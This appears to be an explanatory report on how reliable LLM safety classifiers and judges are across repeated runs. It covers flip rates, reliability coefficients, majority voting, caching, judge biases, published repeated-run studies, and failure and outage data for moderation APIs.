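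Messing used only three judges, and the exact shares depend on which three he chose, but the three judge-related terms together still made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance when he dropped any one judge. Repetition noise also varied by category, which an average over all the categories would hide. The within-text variance ranged from 0.001 for responses in the specialised-advice category to 0.033 for those about sex crimes. If every unstable text had an even chance of either verdict on each run, 0.4 percent and 13 percent of the texts in those categories, respectively, would be unstable, compared with 4 percent in the invented example.

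With human raters, the opposite can be true. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used datasets of toxicity and safety ratings and found that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to get statistically significant results. Each extra response in those datasets comes from a different person with their own opinions, so it is more like adding another judge than calling the same one again.

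### Distance from the cut-off

Real texts can fall anywhere between a near-certain label and an even chance of either. If the scores for one text follow a bell curve, its chance of flipping depends only on how many standard deviations separate its average score from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a text that averages 0.50 gets each label half the time. At an average of 0.52, the less common label appears in 16 percent of calls, at 0.54 in 2.3 percent and at 0.56 in about one call in 700.

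The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of two-run disagreement for a whole set of texts. If scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, the disagreement is about 1.13 times the noise times the density of texts near the cut-off. With nine texts per 1,000 in every hundredth of the scale and noise of 0.02, this gives the 2 percent in the example. Doubling either the noise or the number of texts near the cut-off would double the disagreement. Two companies using the same service can therefore find very different rates of disagreement because they send it different material. A company could also reduce its disagreement by moving the cut-off to a part of the scale where few of its texts score, but it would then be enforcing a different policy.

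The bell curve is only an approximation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's account suggests that rounding on the server may produce only a few fixed scores for a text. If so, a text whose scores all fall on one side of the cut-off will never change classification, however close they are to it. A tester who keeps the scores can check this.

### What identical answers leave open

Suppose a tester who sees only labels sends one text five times, and the classifier passes it each time. If the chance of a flag on each run is *q*, the probability of five passes is (1 − *q*)⁵. This falls to about 5 percent when *q* is 0.45, so at 95 percent confidence the chance of a flag could still be as high as 45 percent.

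| Identical answers | Highest chance of the other label, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger numbers of calls, three divided by that number gives nearly the same limit. Each of the 40 borderline texts in the example has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same label five times in a row, so two or three of them will look stable after five runs.

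If a tester runs 1,000 texts drawn at random from a company's traffic twice and no label changes, the tester can conclude that two runs would disagree on less than about 0.3 percent of that traffic. This takes only 2,000 calls, but the result is an average and gives little evidence about any particular text. It also does not apply to traffic with more borderline material.

Developers who need one label per text sometimes call the classifier several times and use the majority label. The table below gives the chance that this label differs from the one the classifier would return most often in the long run.

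| Chance of the minority label on one call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well for texts that were already fairly stable but barely helps with the least stable ones. In the example, the two-run disagreement would stay at 2 percent for any number of votes, because each of the 40 unstable texts is equally likely to get either result on each run. Yagubyan's experiments also show that gains shrink as votes are added and that hard items stay unstable.

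If the service returns scores, averaging them makes better use of repeated calls than taking a majority vote of the labels. With the noise and cut-off used above, a text whose scores average 0.51 gets the minority label 31 percent of the time from one call, 17 percent from a majority vote of five labels, and 13 percent from the average of five scores.

Voting also changes what a researcher measures. If a classifier flags each of 100 texts one time in five, a single run flags 20 of them on average, while a majority vote over five runs flags about six. If the deployed product makes only one call per message, the voted rate doesn't measure how often the product flags texts.

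### A reliability score can describe the test set

Researchers often summarise repeated runs with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between texts. In the example it is 0.08 divided by 0.09, or 0.89. Mustahsan and colleagues follow a common convention that treats values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.50 as poor, so the classifier's result is well within the good range.

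If the researcher calculates the ICC on the 40 borderline texts alone, it is zero, because all 40 have the same flag probability and all the variance comes from repetition. Adding plainly harmful texts raises the ICC, even though the classifier has not changed. A set with 500 texts that the classifier always flags, 460 that it never flags and the same 40 borderline ones gives an ICC of 0.96. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean either an inconsistent system or a set of tasks that differ too little in difficulty.

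With few runs, the ICC estimate can also be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the between-text part as the variance of the text averages, which still includes some run-to-run noise. With five runs of the 40 borderline texts, their formula would give an ICC of about 0.17 even if the true value were zero. The error is negligible at 64 runs, the number they used in most of their experiments. It can be removed by dividing the within-text variance by the number of runs and subtracting the result from the variance of the text averages.

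Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the general problem using a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a yes-or-no test rank the things being tested. Zhu built short answers to science questions from known statements, so the right verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks. A perfect marker would therefore get almost the same coefficient, so 0.52 can't be read as a measure of the judge's reliability.

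In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72 percent and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. It was 0.451 for a judge with 10 percent errors on one set of answers, and 0.457 for a judge with 20 percent errors on a more varied set. The simulations are better evidence than the near-perfect match on the real answers, which Zhu concedes was partly luck. The judge's errors on those answers came in clusters, which raised KR-20. Without clustering, the same error rates would have given about 0.47.

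KR-20 and the ICC both depend on the test set, rising when the texts differ more from one another, but Zhu's numbers do not carry over from one to the other because KR-20 compares checklist lines and the ICC compares runs. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a third coefficient with the same dependence. They vary the wording of the instructions, estimate the underlying quality of each sample, and divide the variance of those estimates by the sum of that variance and the remaining uncertainty. They treat a result above 0.7 as acceptable and write that a low one suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that samples of similar quality would lower the coefficient for any judge. This objection seems right about a fixed pass mark. It is weaker when Choi and colleagues compare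 several judges on the same samples, because the spread in quality is then the same for all of them, although Zhu points out that clustered errors can still put a worse judge ahead.

The same caution applies to Yagubyan's study. He had two OpenAI models score pairs of responses 50 times on a ten-point scale and found ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77, which he reads as poor to moderate and moderate to good. He had deliberately chosen responses that were all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Repeated scores for the same response varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the responses had differed in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points and the variation between runs had stayed the same, the ICC would have been about 0.92.

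The 0.6-point figure is more useful to another tester than either ICC, because a more varied test set does not by itself change it. No measure for labels transfers equally well to other test sets. In the example, two runs disagree on 2 percent of the whole set but on 50 percent of the borderline texts, so the disagreement rate, like an ICC, needs to be reported with a description of the texts.

### Runs that share a cause

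All these calculations assume that calls are independent, but calls made minutes apart may share the same server conditions and therefore the same rounding. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), which proposes evaluating models jointly on many parties' machines, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. The first is the average variance within one configuration of hardware and settings, and the second is the variance between the averages of different configurations. Runs that all use one configuration can reveal only the first part.

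Suppose the classifier in the example runs on two replicas and each run goes entirely to one of them. The first replica flags borderline texts 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, so their average rates are 9.6 and 10.4 percent. A researcher who makes five runs in ten minutes and reaches the first replica every time will get an average near 9.6 percent with an apparent standard error of 0.14 points. The long-run rate of 10 percent is almost three standard errors away. More runs in the same ten minutes would shrink the standard error but leave the average near 9.6 percent. Runs on different days and at different hours may reach both replicas.

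A tester can look for a shared cause by comparing two estimates of the run-to-run noise. The first is the standard deviation of the run averages. For the second, the tester calculates the variance of each text's labels across runs, averages these variances, divides by the number of texts and takes the square root. If calls are independent, both methods estimate the same quantity, and Wang shows that the second is far more precise. In his demonstration with 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, the first method's estimate of the variance was about 500 times as variable as the second's. In the 1,000-text example, five runs would usually put the first figure between 0.11 and 0.53 points and the second between 0.30 and 0.33.

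Anything that pushes many texts in the same direction during one run raises the first figure but barely changes the second. If runs were divided at random between the two replicas, the first figure's true value would be about 0.51 and the second would stay near 0.32. Five runs are too few to detect this gap reliably. A few dozen would often be enough, but only if they reached both replicas.

Caching is the extreme case of a shared cause. A hundred identical answers from a provider's cache count as only one, so the limit on the chance of the other label remains at 95 percent. The cache may also be in the tester's own software. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off response caching for their repeated runs so that each one would produce a new answer. Users of a commercial service can switch off only the caches they control. Adding a space to the text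 might get around a provider's cache, but the texts would no longer be identical, and the added space could change the classifier's answer.

When a service caches labels, a user who sends exactly the same text again gets the same label, which is enough for some purposes. The repeated label provides no evidence about what the classifier would have returned if the first call had come at another time, or about how it would label a near-copy of the text.

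### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated runs can expose only errors that vary from run to run. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first of two responses would agree with itself perfectly and have the largest possible bias. They tested 21 language models as judges and found a milder form of this in two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For both models, agreement between repeated runs was 0.95 or higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the team showed every pair of responses in both orders, the share of wins for one position was 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini. More runs in the original order would have reproduced this bias without revealing it.

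In the 1,000-text example, suppose that 30 of the 880 texts the classifier never flags are harmful and that it makes no other errors on average. The true rate of harmful texts is then 13 percent, but the share of texts flagged still averages 10 percent, whether over five runs or five hundred.

More texts do not help either, and they can make the published result more misleading. With 100 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval around 10 percent would include 13 percent. The interval narrows to about 8.1 to 11.9 percent with 1,000 texts, and to about 9.2 to 10.8 percent with 5,000. Messing found this pattern in simulations in which the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions shifted the results. Conventional confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the added items narrowed the interval without reducing the shift.

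Adding judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges each miss a different 30 harmful texts, a human reviewer can find the missed texts by checking those on which the judges disagree. But if all three miss the same 30, they agree perfectly and the measured rate is as wrong as it would be with one judge.

Human labels and other outside standards of correctness also need some checking. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface features of a text. These predictors reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A judge could therefore match many such labels by relying on surface features. A more demanding test of a safety classifier would include pairs of texts that look almost alike but have different correct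 labels, such as a question about how shoplifters avoid detection and one about how shops detect them.

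## What repeated-run experiments found

Researchers who have repeated the same judgments disagree about how much the results vary. One team calls the variation between runs of safety classifiers "negligible", while a researcher who tested prompted judges suggests much more variation by referring to a coin flip in his paper's title. The two experiments used different texts, settings and measures of stability, which explains much of the disagreement.

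### Five runs on clear-cut texts

In the most direct test of safety classifiers, Waibl and colleagues ran their content-moderation tests five times on two sets of texts. The input set has 1,400 user requests, 1,100 of them harmful. The output set has 1,300 requests paired with chatbot replies, 1,000 of them harmful. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models ran at the provider's default, and a guard model called X-Guard ran at 0.01. The prompted judges had to answer with a one-word label, and the team switched off or minimized their written reasoning.

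Usage quotas cut short the tests of two commercial services, leaving 45 combinations of system and dataset with all five runs. Across these 45, the standard deviation of accuracy (the share of texts labelled correctly) was at most 0.74 percentage points. The team therefore considers the limited number of texts the main source of uncertainty. For every system, the interval for sampling error was wider than the interval for run-to-run variation.

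The gap was especially wide for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which the team called through the alias omni-moderation-latest.

| Dataset | Harmful texts flagged | 95% interval from repetition | 95% interval from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 74.1% | ±0.1 points | 71.4% to 76.6% |
| Output | 69.9% | ±0.0 points | 67.0% to 72.7% |

These intervals are narrow enough to work out the underlying counts. On the output set, the endpoint must have flagged 699 of the 1,000 harmful replies in all five runs, because a difference of one reply in one run would have rounded to ±0.1. On the input set, it flagged about 815 of the 1,100 harmful requests, and the count varied by one to three. Because this count varied, a cache cannot have supplied every answer.

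The endpoint also missed about 285 harmful requests in each run. Because the total varied so little, nearly all of these must have been the same requests each time.

The ranking of the best systems was equally steady. The team compared the five systems with the highest detection rates on each dataset in pairs, and every comparison led to the same conclusion in all five runs. More runs would not have settled the remaining doubts about false alarms, because with only 300 harmless texts, a classifier that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3 percent.

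The test setup may explain some of the consistency between runs. The team ran ten of the guard models in batches of 512 on a GPU it rented, and five of the ten had a repetition interval of ±0.0 on the input set. If the batches were the same in every run, the rounding was too, and these five results would be weaker evidence about live services than the result for OpenAI's endpoint.

One model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which the team called through a hosting company, gave no readable verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 requests, depending on the run, even though the temperature was zero. The published accuracy excludes these requests, so the set of texts behind the average changed from run to run.

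The team also compared its results with a single run from about six months earlier. On the input set, 17 of 22 systems were within two percentage points of their earlier detection rate, and the rate for OpenAI's endpoint had changed by 0.1 points. Most of the larger changes came from the team's revised settings and rules for reading replies, which changed one guard model's rate by 9 points. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 4.3 points, about seven times its repetition interval of ±0.6, and the team could not identify why.

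### How many labels changed

The team's appendix on repeated runs gives the spread of the averages but not the share of texts that changed label. If texts change label independently of one another, the share labelled differently in two runs can be roughly estimated as twice the number of texts multiplied by the variance of the flagged rate across runs. The table applies this formula to the harmful requests in the input set.

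| System | Temperature | Repetition interval | Estimated two-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | not applicable | ±0.1 points | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, hosted by Together AI | 0 | ±0.1 points | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | ±0.3 points | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | ±0.4 points | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | provider's default | ±0.6 points | 5% |
| X-Guard | 0.01 | ±0.9 points | 12% |

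Five runs give an imprecise estimate of a variance, so the true disagreement could plausibly be as low as a third of the figure shown or as high as eight times that figure. The estimates are too high if something in one run shifted the results for many texts together. They would be too low only if gains and losses of flags tended to cancel out within each run, which seems unlikely.

Even with this uncertainty, the systems clearly differ. The estimate is one or two harmful requests in 1,100 for OpenAI's endpoint and more than a hundred for X-Guard. By the same calculation, the largest standard deviation of accuracy, 0.0074, corresponds to a disagreement of 14 or 15 percent. A system could change about one label in seven between runs and still meet the team's description of "negligible". That figure is probably too high, however, because it is the largest of 45 rough estimates, and most of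 the systems were much steadier.

Waibl and colleagues also kept only requests that are unambiguously harmful or harmless, and two of the researchers approved each request. The team expects borderline texts to cause more false alarms but did not test any. A platform that receives many ambiguous messages could see far more label changes than these estimates suggest.

However, a text that is clear to a human reader can still score close to a classifier's cut-off. OpenAI's endpoint missed a quarter of the harmful requests, so its scores fell on both sides of its cut-offs even in this set. If many scores had been very close to a cut-off, ordinary noise would have changed more labels. The published rates do not show how many were close, so we can't tell from this result how the endpoint treats borderline texts.

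### Choosing between two good answers

Yagubyan measured changes in individual verdicts directly, but on a different task. He collected 29 questions, each with two answers, in ten categories including writing, coding and ethics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, picked the better answer or marked a tie. Each model repeated every comparison 50 times at temperature 1.

The mean flip rate was 13.6 percent, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. At the other extreme, each judge had a flip rate above 20 percent on eight questions. The highest was 56 percent, on a reasoning question. (A flip rate can exceed 50 percent here because there are three possible verdicts.)

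Yagubyan describes the experiment as a stress test. Both answers in each pair were good, so close calls were common by design. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When two answers are nearly equal, there is often little to make a judge pick the same one twice.

He then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero. The mean flip rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A small part of the drop may come from using ten trials instead of 50, because unstable items look steadier over fewer trials. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of them split evenly.

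Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's servers, but the order of the answers may also have contributed. He shuffled the two answers between trials, so a judge that always picked the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time, even if it were consistent for any given order. Both judges showed a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 questions. If he also shuffled the answers in the temperature-zero test, their order could explain some of the remaining flips, including the even split. Repeating the trials separately for each order would distinguish the two causes.

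The 13.6 percent also includes the effect of shuffling the input, so it does not measure run-to-run variability from random sampling alone. Shuffling would not affect a classifier that grades one text at a time.

Yagubyan tested how many trials give a stable result by drawing smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checking how often each sample's majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6 percent of the time. Three trials were enough to reach 90 percent agreement, and 11 were enough to reach 95 percent.

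These numbers are averages over easy and hard questions. On the 14 questions with a mean flip rate below 10 percent, three trials were enough for a 95 percent match. The other 15 questions needed 15 trials to reach a 90 percent match, and 50 trials were not enough for 95 percent. A tester who ran 11 trials on every question would waste most of the calls made on easy questions and still leave the hardest ones unresolved.

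A stable majority also depends on the judge and the wording of its instructions. Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning and tested both versions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts also differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

### Low self-agreement and steady accuracy

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found lower consistency with a different set of judges. They ran three open-weight models on their own servers, mostly at a temperature of 0.6, and had each one judge the same texts three times. In one main task, SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. In the other, MT-Bench, they judged which of two chatbot conversations was better, with ties allowed.

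They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.8 is good. Accuracy in the last column is the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries that humans labeled consistent and its accuracy on those they labeled inconsistent.

| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, mean and standard deviation of single runs |
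|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% ± 2.06 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% ± 0.50 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% ± 0.32 points |

On MT-Bench, even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models rate summaries from the SummEval dataset from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed well across runs on coherence and factual consistency but poorly on fluency. Llama 3.1, the least consistent judge on the other two tasks, was the most consistent on fluency. A judge's consistency on one question therefore doesn't reliably predict its consistency on another, even for the same text.

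On SummaC, a judge's accuracy can stay steady across runs even when individual labels change. DeepSeek-R1's alpha of 0.628 on this two-label task means that two runs disagree on up to 19 percent of the texts, with the maximum occurring if the judge uses both labels equally often. If that many labels change independently, accuracy on the 5,212 test summaries should have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points; the measured value was 0.50. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives up to 11 percent disagreement and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, against a measured 0.32.

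Llama 3.1's accuracy varied by 2.06 points across three runs. If its labels had changed independently of one another, the expected variation would be about 0.6 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the difference suggests that many labels shifted in the same direction in at least one run.

Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3, 2.3 for Llama 3.1 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the errors in single runs were therefore random, and voting removed some of those. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off sampling, which makes the output repeatable, and report that performance got worse. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than the usual difference between single runs of the same judge.

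They also tested whether better instructions would help. Adding worked examples, asking the model to reason step by step, or doing both changed self-agreement on SummaC by less than 0.02 for every judge. Two of the three models already reason in writing by default, so the test of step-by-step reasoning is most informative for Llama 3.1, whose self-agreement went from 0.326 to 0.322.

Yagubyan tested judgments of quality, not safety labels, as did Haldar and Hockenmaier. Choosing the better of two good essays is a different task from deciding whether a message contains a threat. Their results show that prompted judges can be unstable, but neither the 13.6 percent flip rate nor the alpha values should be used as an estimate for a safety classifier.

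### Repeated safety judgments

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) repeatedly asked 11 language models, at temperature zero, which of two chatbot replies was safer or whether they were equally safe. The dataset has 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

Results hardly changed between runs for eight of the 11 judges, but they changed by 3.1 to 5.7 percent for the other three, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. If these figures refer to individual judgments, they amount to about 70 to 130 of the 2,303 pairs. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

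Judges that gave steady results across repeated runs could still be easily biased. Claude 3 Haiku was one of the eight steady judges, but swapping the order of the replies shifted its results by 29 percentage points in favour of the second reply, far more than rerunning it did.

In another test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared each reply with a copy that began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. Both versions had the same harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97 percent on a scale where zero means no bias.

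These judgments are closer to safety classification than judgments of essays and summaries, but they are still comparisons, whereas a content filter labels a single message. Chance and Chang repeated judgments of single posts in their study of slurs, but only three times each.

### Grading a saved reply or generating a new one

In all of these experiments, the researchers kept the texts fixed and repeated only the judgment. Researchers evaluating chatbots often send the same prompt to the chatbot again and grade the new reply instead. The two methods measure different things, and readers may not be able to tell which was used if a report says only that researchers "ran the evaluation five times".

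Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define generating replies and judging them as separate steps. A model produces one or more sampled replies to each harmful prompt. An automated judge then labels each reply 1 if it gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 if it does not. The unsafe rate is the average of these labels, first over the replies to each prompt and then over all prompts. The formula accounts for the number of replies the model generated but treats each reply's label as fixed.

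A real judge may give the same reply different labels on different runs, which the formula does not account for. To separate this variation from variation in the replies, a researcher has to save the replies and grade each one more than once. Generating more replies does not separate the two, because each new reply also gets a new judgment.

| Design for one prompt | Source of variation in the labels |
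|---|---|
| One saved reply, graded five times | Judge |
| Five new replies, each graded once | Chatbot and judge together |
| Five saved replies, each graded five times | Both, and the researcher can separate them |

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 30 percent of the time. Even with a judge that never makes a mistake, two new replies would get different labels 42 percent of the time. If the judge picked the wrong label at random on 5 percent of calls, that figure would rise only to 43.5 percent, so the judge's errors would barely show. Grading the same saved reply twice would reveal them, because the two labels would differ 9.5 percent of the time rather than never.

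If a researcher grades the same saved replies five times and the labels stay stable, that shows the judge is consistent, but not that the chatbot would give equally safe replies if asked again.

Latif and colleagues collected one answer per prompt in their main audit. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that can write out its reasoning before answering, gave unsafe answers 18.3 percent of the time with reasoning off and 20.0 percent with it on. The 1.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Grading the saved answers again would show how much of such a gap could come from the judge. Generating new answers would show whether the gap persists, but each unsafe rate would then include variation from both the model and the judge.

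In their audit, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each reply's reasoning and final answer separately. One measure counts a reply as unsafe if either part is unsafe, which can make unstable labels more common. If the judge has a 10 percent chance of flagging each part of a borderline reply and the two calls are independent, the combined label is "unsafe" 19 percent of the time. Two gradings of the same saved reply would then disagree in 31 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for one part alone. A repeated run therefore has to repeat every judgment that goes into the final label.

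The repeated-run design that matches a live product depends on what the user does. If a user resends an identical message, the classifier judges the same text again. If the user asks the chatbot for another answer, an output filter has to judge new text. An operator who wants to know how often a second attempt gets through needs to measure the two cases separately.

### "Negligible" and "coin flip"

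The two descriptions differ partly because Waibl and colleagues looked at accuracy over 1,300 or 1,400 texts, which they describe as stable, while Yagubyan looked at verdicts on individual questions, which he describes as unstable. If a safety classifier had the flip rates that Yagubyan found, its accuracy over 1,400 texts would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points. The largest that Waibl and colleagues observed was 0.74 points, so the same judge could fit both descriptions. With only 29 texts, as in Yagubyan's experiment, the same flip rates could produce a standard deviation of about 6 points.

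The unit of analysis does not fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. The estimated disagreement for OpenAI's moderation endpoint is about 0.1 percent, and even eight times that would be far below the instability of Yagubyan's judges. The choice of texts probably also matters, since Waibl and colleagues left out ambiguous cases and Yagubyan looked for close ones, but neither study tests this explanation well. Yagubyan found a mean flip rate of 2.9 percent on easy questions and 23.6 percent on hard ones, but he used the flip rate itself to decide which questions were hard, which guaranteed a large difference. His comparison of categories avoids this circularity. Flip rates for knowledge and role-play questions were below 5 percent for both judges, while GPT-4o-mini's rate on coding questions reached 39 percent. However, most categories had only two to four questions, and the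 differences were not statistically significant for either judge.

The type of verdict may also affect how consistent a judge is. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that self-agreement was lower for all three models when they chose between conversations than when they gave a yes-or-no label to a summary. The texts and the number of possible labels also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of verdict type. Eight of the 11 judges tested by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant hardly changed their results when choosing between two texts, so such choices do not always cause instability.

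Temperature has the best experimental support as a cause of run-to-run variability, because Yagubyan changed it while keeping the questions and judges the same. Lowering it reduced flip rates by 79 percent for one judge and 43 percent for the other. The pattern is less clear across the models that Waibl and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-nano both ran at the provider's default sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 had a repetition interval of ±0.6 on the input set and GPT-5-nano had one of ±0.2. None of these studies tested whether judging safety rather than quality makes a difference on its own.

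None of these experiments repeatedly tested the same safety classifier on both clear and difficult texts. Waibl and colleagues used suitable difficult texts in their jailbreak tests, which disguise harmful requests to get them past a filter, but they ran those tests only once and did not set the temperature. They assume that results would vary as little between runs as they did for ordinary requests, but acknowledge that the variation could be larger because disguised requests are closer to the point where a classifier changes its decision.

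## How often the services fail

Researchers who repeat runs can compare only the calls that return an answer, and Waibl and colleagues lost some of their repetitions to usage quotas. Little information is available on how often commercial moderation endpoints fail. Providers publish notices of outages, but none appears to have published the share of calls that fail.

### What the caller sees

A web service attaches a three-digit status code to each reply. Codes in the 200s mean the server handled the request, codes in the 400s usually indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a fault on the server.

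| Failure | Usual sign | Does an immediate retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Code 429 | Rarely; the caller has to wait for the limit to reset |
| Server error | Code 500 or 503 | Often, except during an outage |
| Timeout | Code 408 or 504, or no reply before the caller stops waiting | Sometimes |
| Refusal | Code 200, with text declining to grade | Rarely, because the same text tends to cause it again |
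| Unreadable output | Code 200, with no label the program can find | Sometimes, if the output varies |
| Wrong scores | Code 200, with scores in the usual format | No, and the caller has no reason to try |

The caller's settings affect how many calls time out. Nearly all the general-purpose models that Waibl and colleagues tested took more than half a second per text, so an application that waits only half a second would record many of their calls as failures. The service may also finish the work after the caller has given up. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe long requests at Microsoft where the front end returned a timeout error (code 408) but the servers behind it eventually completed the job.

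Counting failures by status code can also be misleading. Microsoft runs a content filter on the prompts and replies of the models it hosts in Azure OpenAI. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the service returns code 400 when the filter blocks a prompt and code 200 when the filter fails to check a reply. A count based only on these codes would therefore include blocked prompts as failures and miss the unchecked replies.

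### Rate limits

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but the company limits how much each account can send. According to the *omni-moderation* page, the free tier allows 250 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute, with at most 5,000 requests a day. The highest tier allows 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. An account reaches the token limit before the per-minute request limit if its texts average more than 40 tokens on the free tier, or more than 100 on the highest.

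Suppose a researcher on the free tier wants to score 1,000 chatbot replies of 200 tokens each. One run takes at least 20 minutes. Five runs take at least 100 minutes and use the full daily limit of 5,000 requests, which leaves none for retries. On the highest tier, one run takes about 24 seconds.

A service can return a rate-limit code even when traffic is light. In *Moderation API always returns 429*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports getting the code for a single request containing only the word "hello". The account settings showed limits of 250 requests and 5,000 tokens a minute, and the user wondered whether an empty prepaid balance was the cause. Another user, in *There are no rate limits headers in response* (2025), found that the endpoint's successful replies lacked the usual rate-limit headers, so a program could not use them to check how close it was to the limit.

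Rate limits and server errors can also occur together. In *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, users describe server errors (code 500) from OpenAI's new moderation model and rate-limit errors (code 429) from the older one, soon after the new model's release. Forum posts like these show that a kind of failure happens, but the number of posts doesn't indicate how often, because people post when something breaks.

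### A normal reply with wrong scores

On September 19, 2023, OpenAI began investigating a fault in its moderation endpoint, which was returning incorrect scores with no error code. According to OpenAI's notice, *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the company went back to an earlier working version the next morning and declared the results correct again four minutes later. The fault lasted about a day and affected ChatGPT as well as outside developers. OpenAI did not say in the notice how wrong the scores were, or whether they were too high or too low.

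An ordinary uptime figure would not show this fault. A typical monitor sends a request at regular intervals and checks that a reply with a success code arrives in time. If every call that day returned a correctly formatted score between 0 and 1, the monitor would have recorded 100 percent uptime, and an application that retries only after an error would not have retried.

To catch wrong scores, a monitor has to send texts whose usual scores are already known. If "how to shoplift" had scored about 0.62 for months and suddenly scored 0.05, the operator would have a reason to look further, even if the call returned a normal status code. The monitor would need texts from several categories, because a fault in one category might not affect scores in another.

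### Outages on public status pages

The most systematic public data on outages come from *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025). It covers every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The data cover eight services, and the OpenAI records go back to February 2021. The table shows four of the eight.

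| Service | Mean daily availability | Days without an outage | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 99.82% | 92.7% | 1.23 hours | 1.99 days |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 88.9% | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days |
| Anthropic API | 99.92% | 94.0% | 0.77 hours | 2.09 days |
| Claude | 99.84% | 93.1% | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days |

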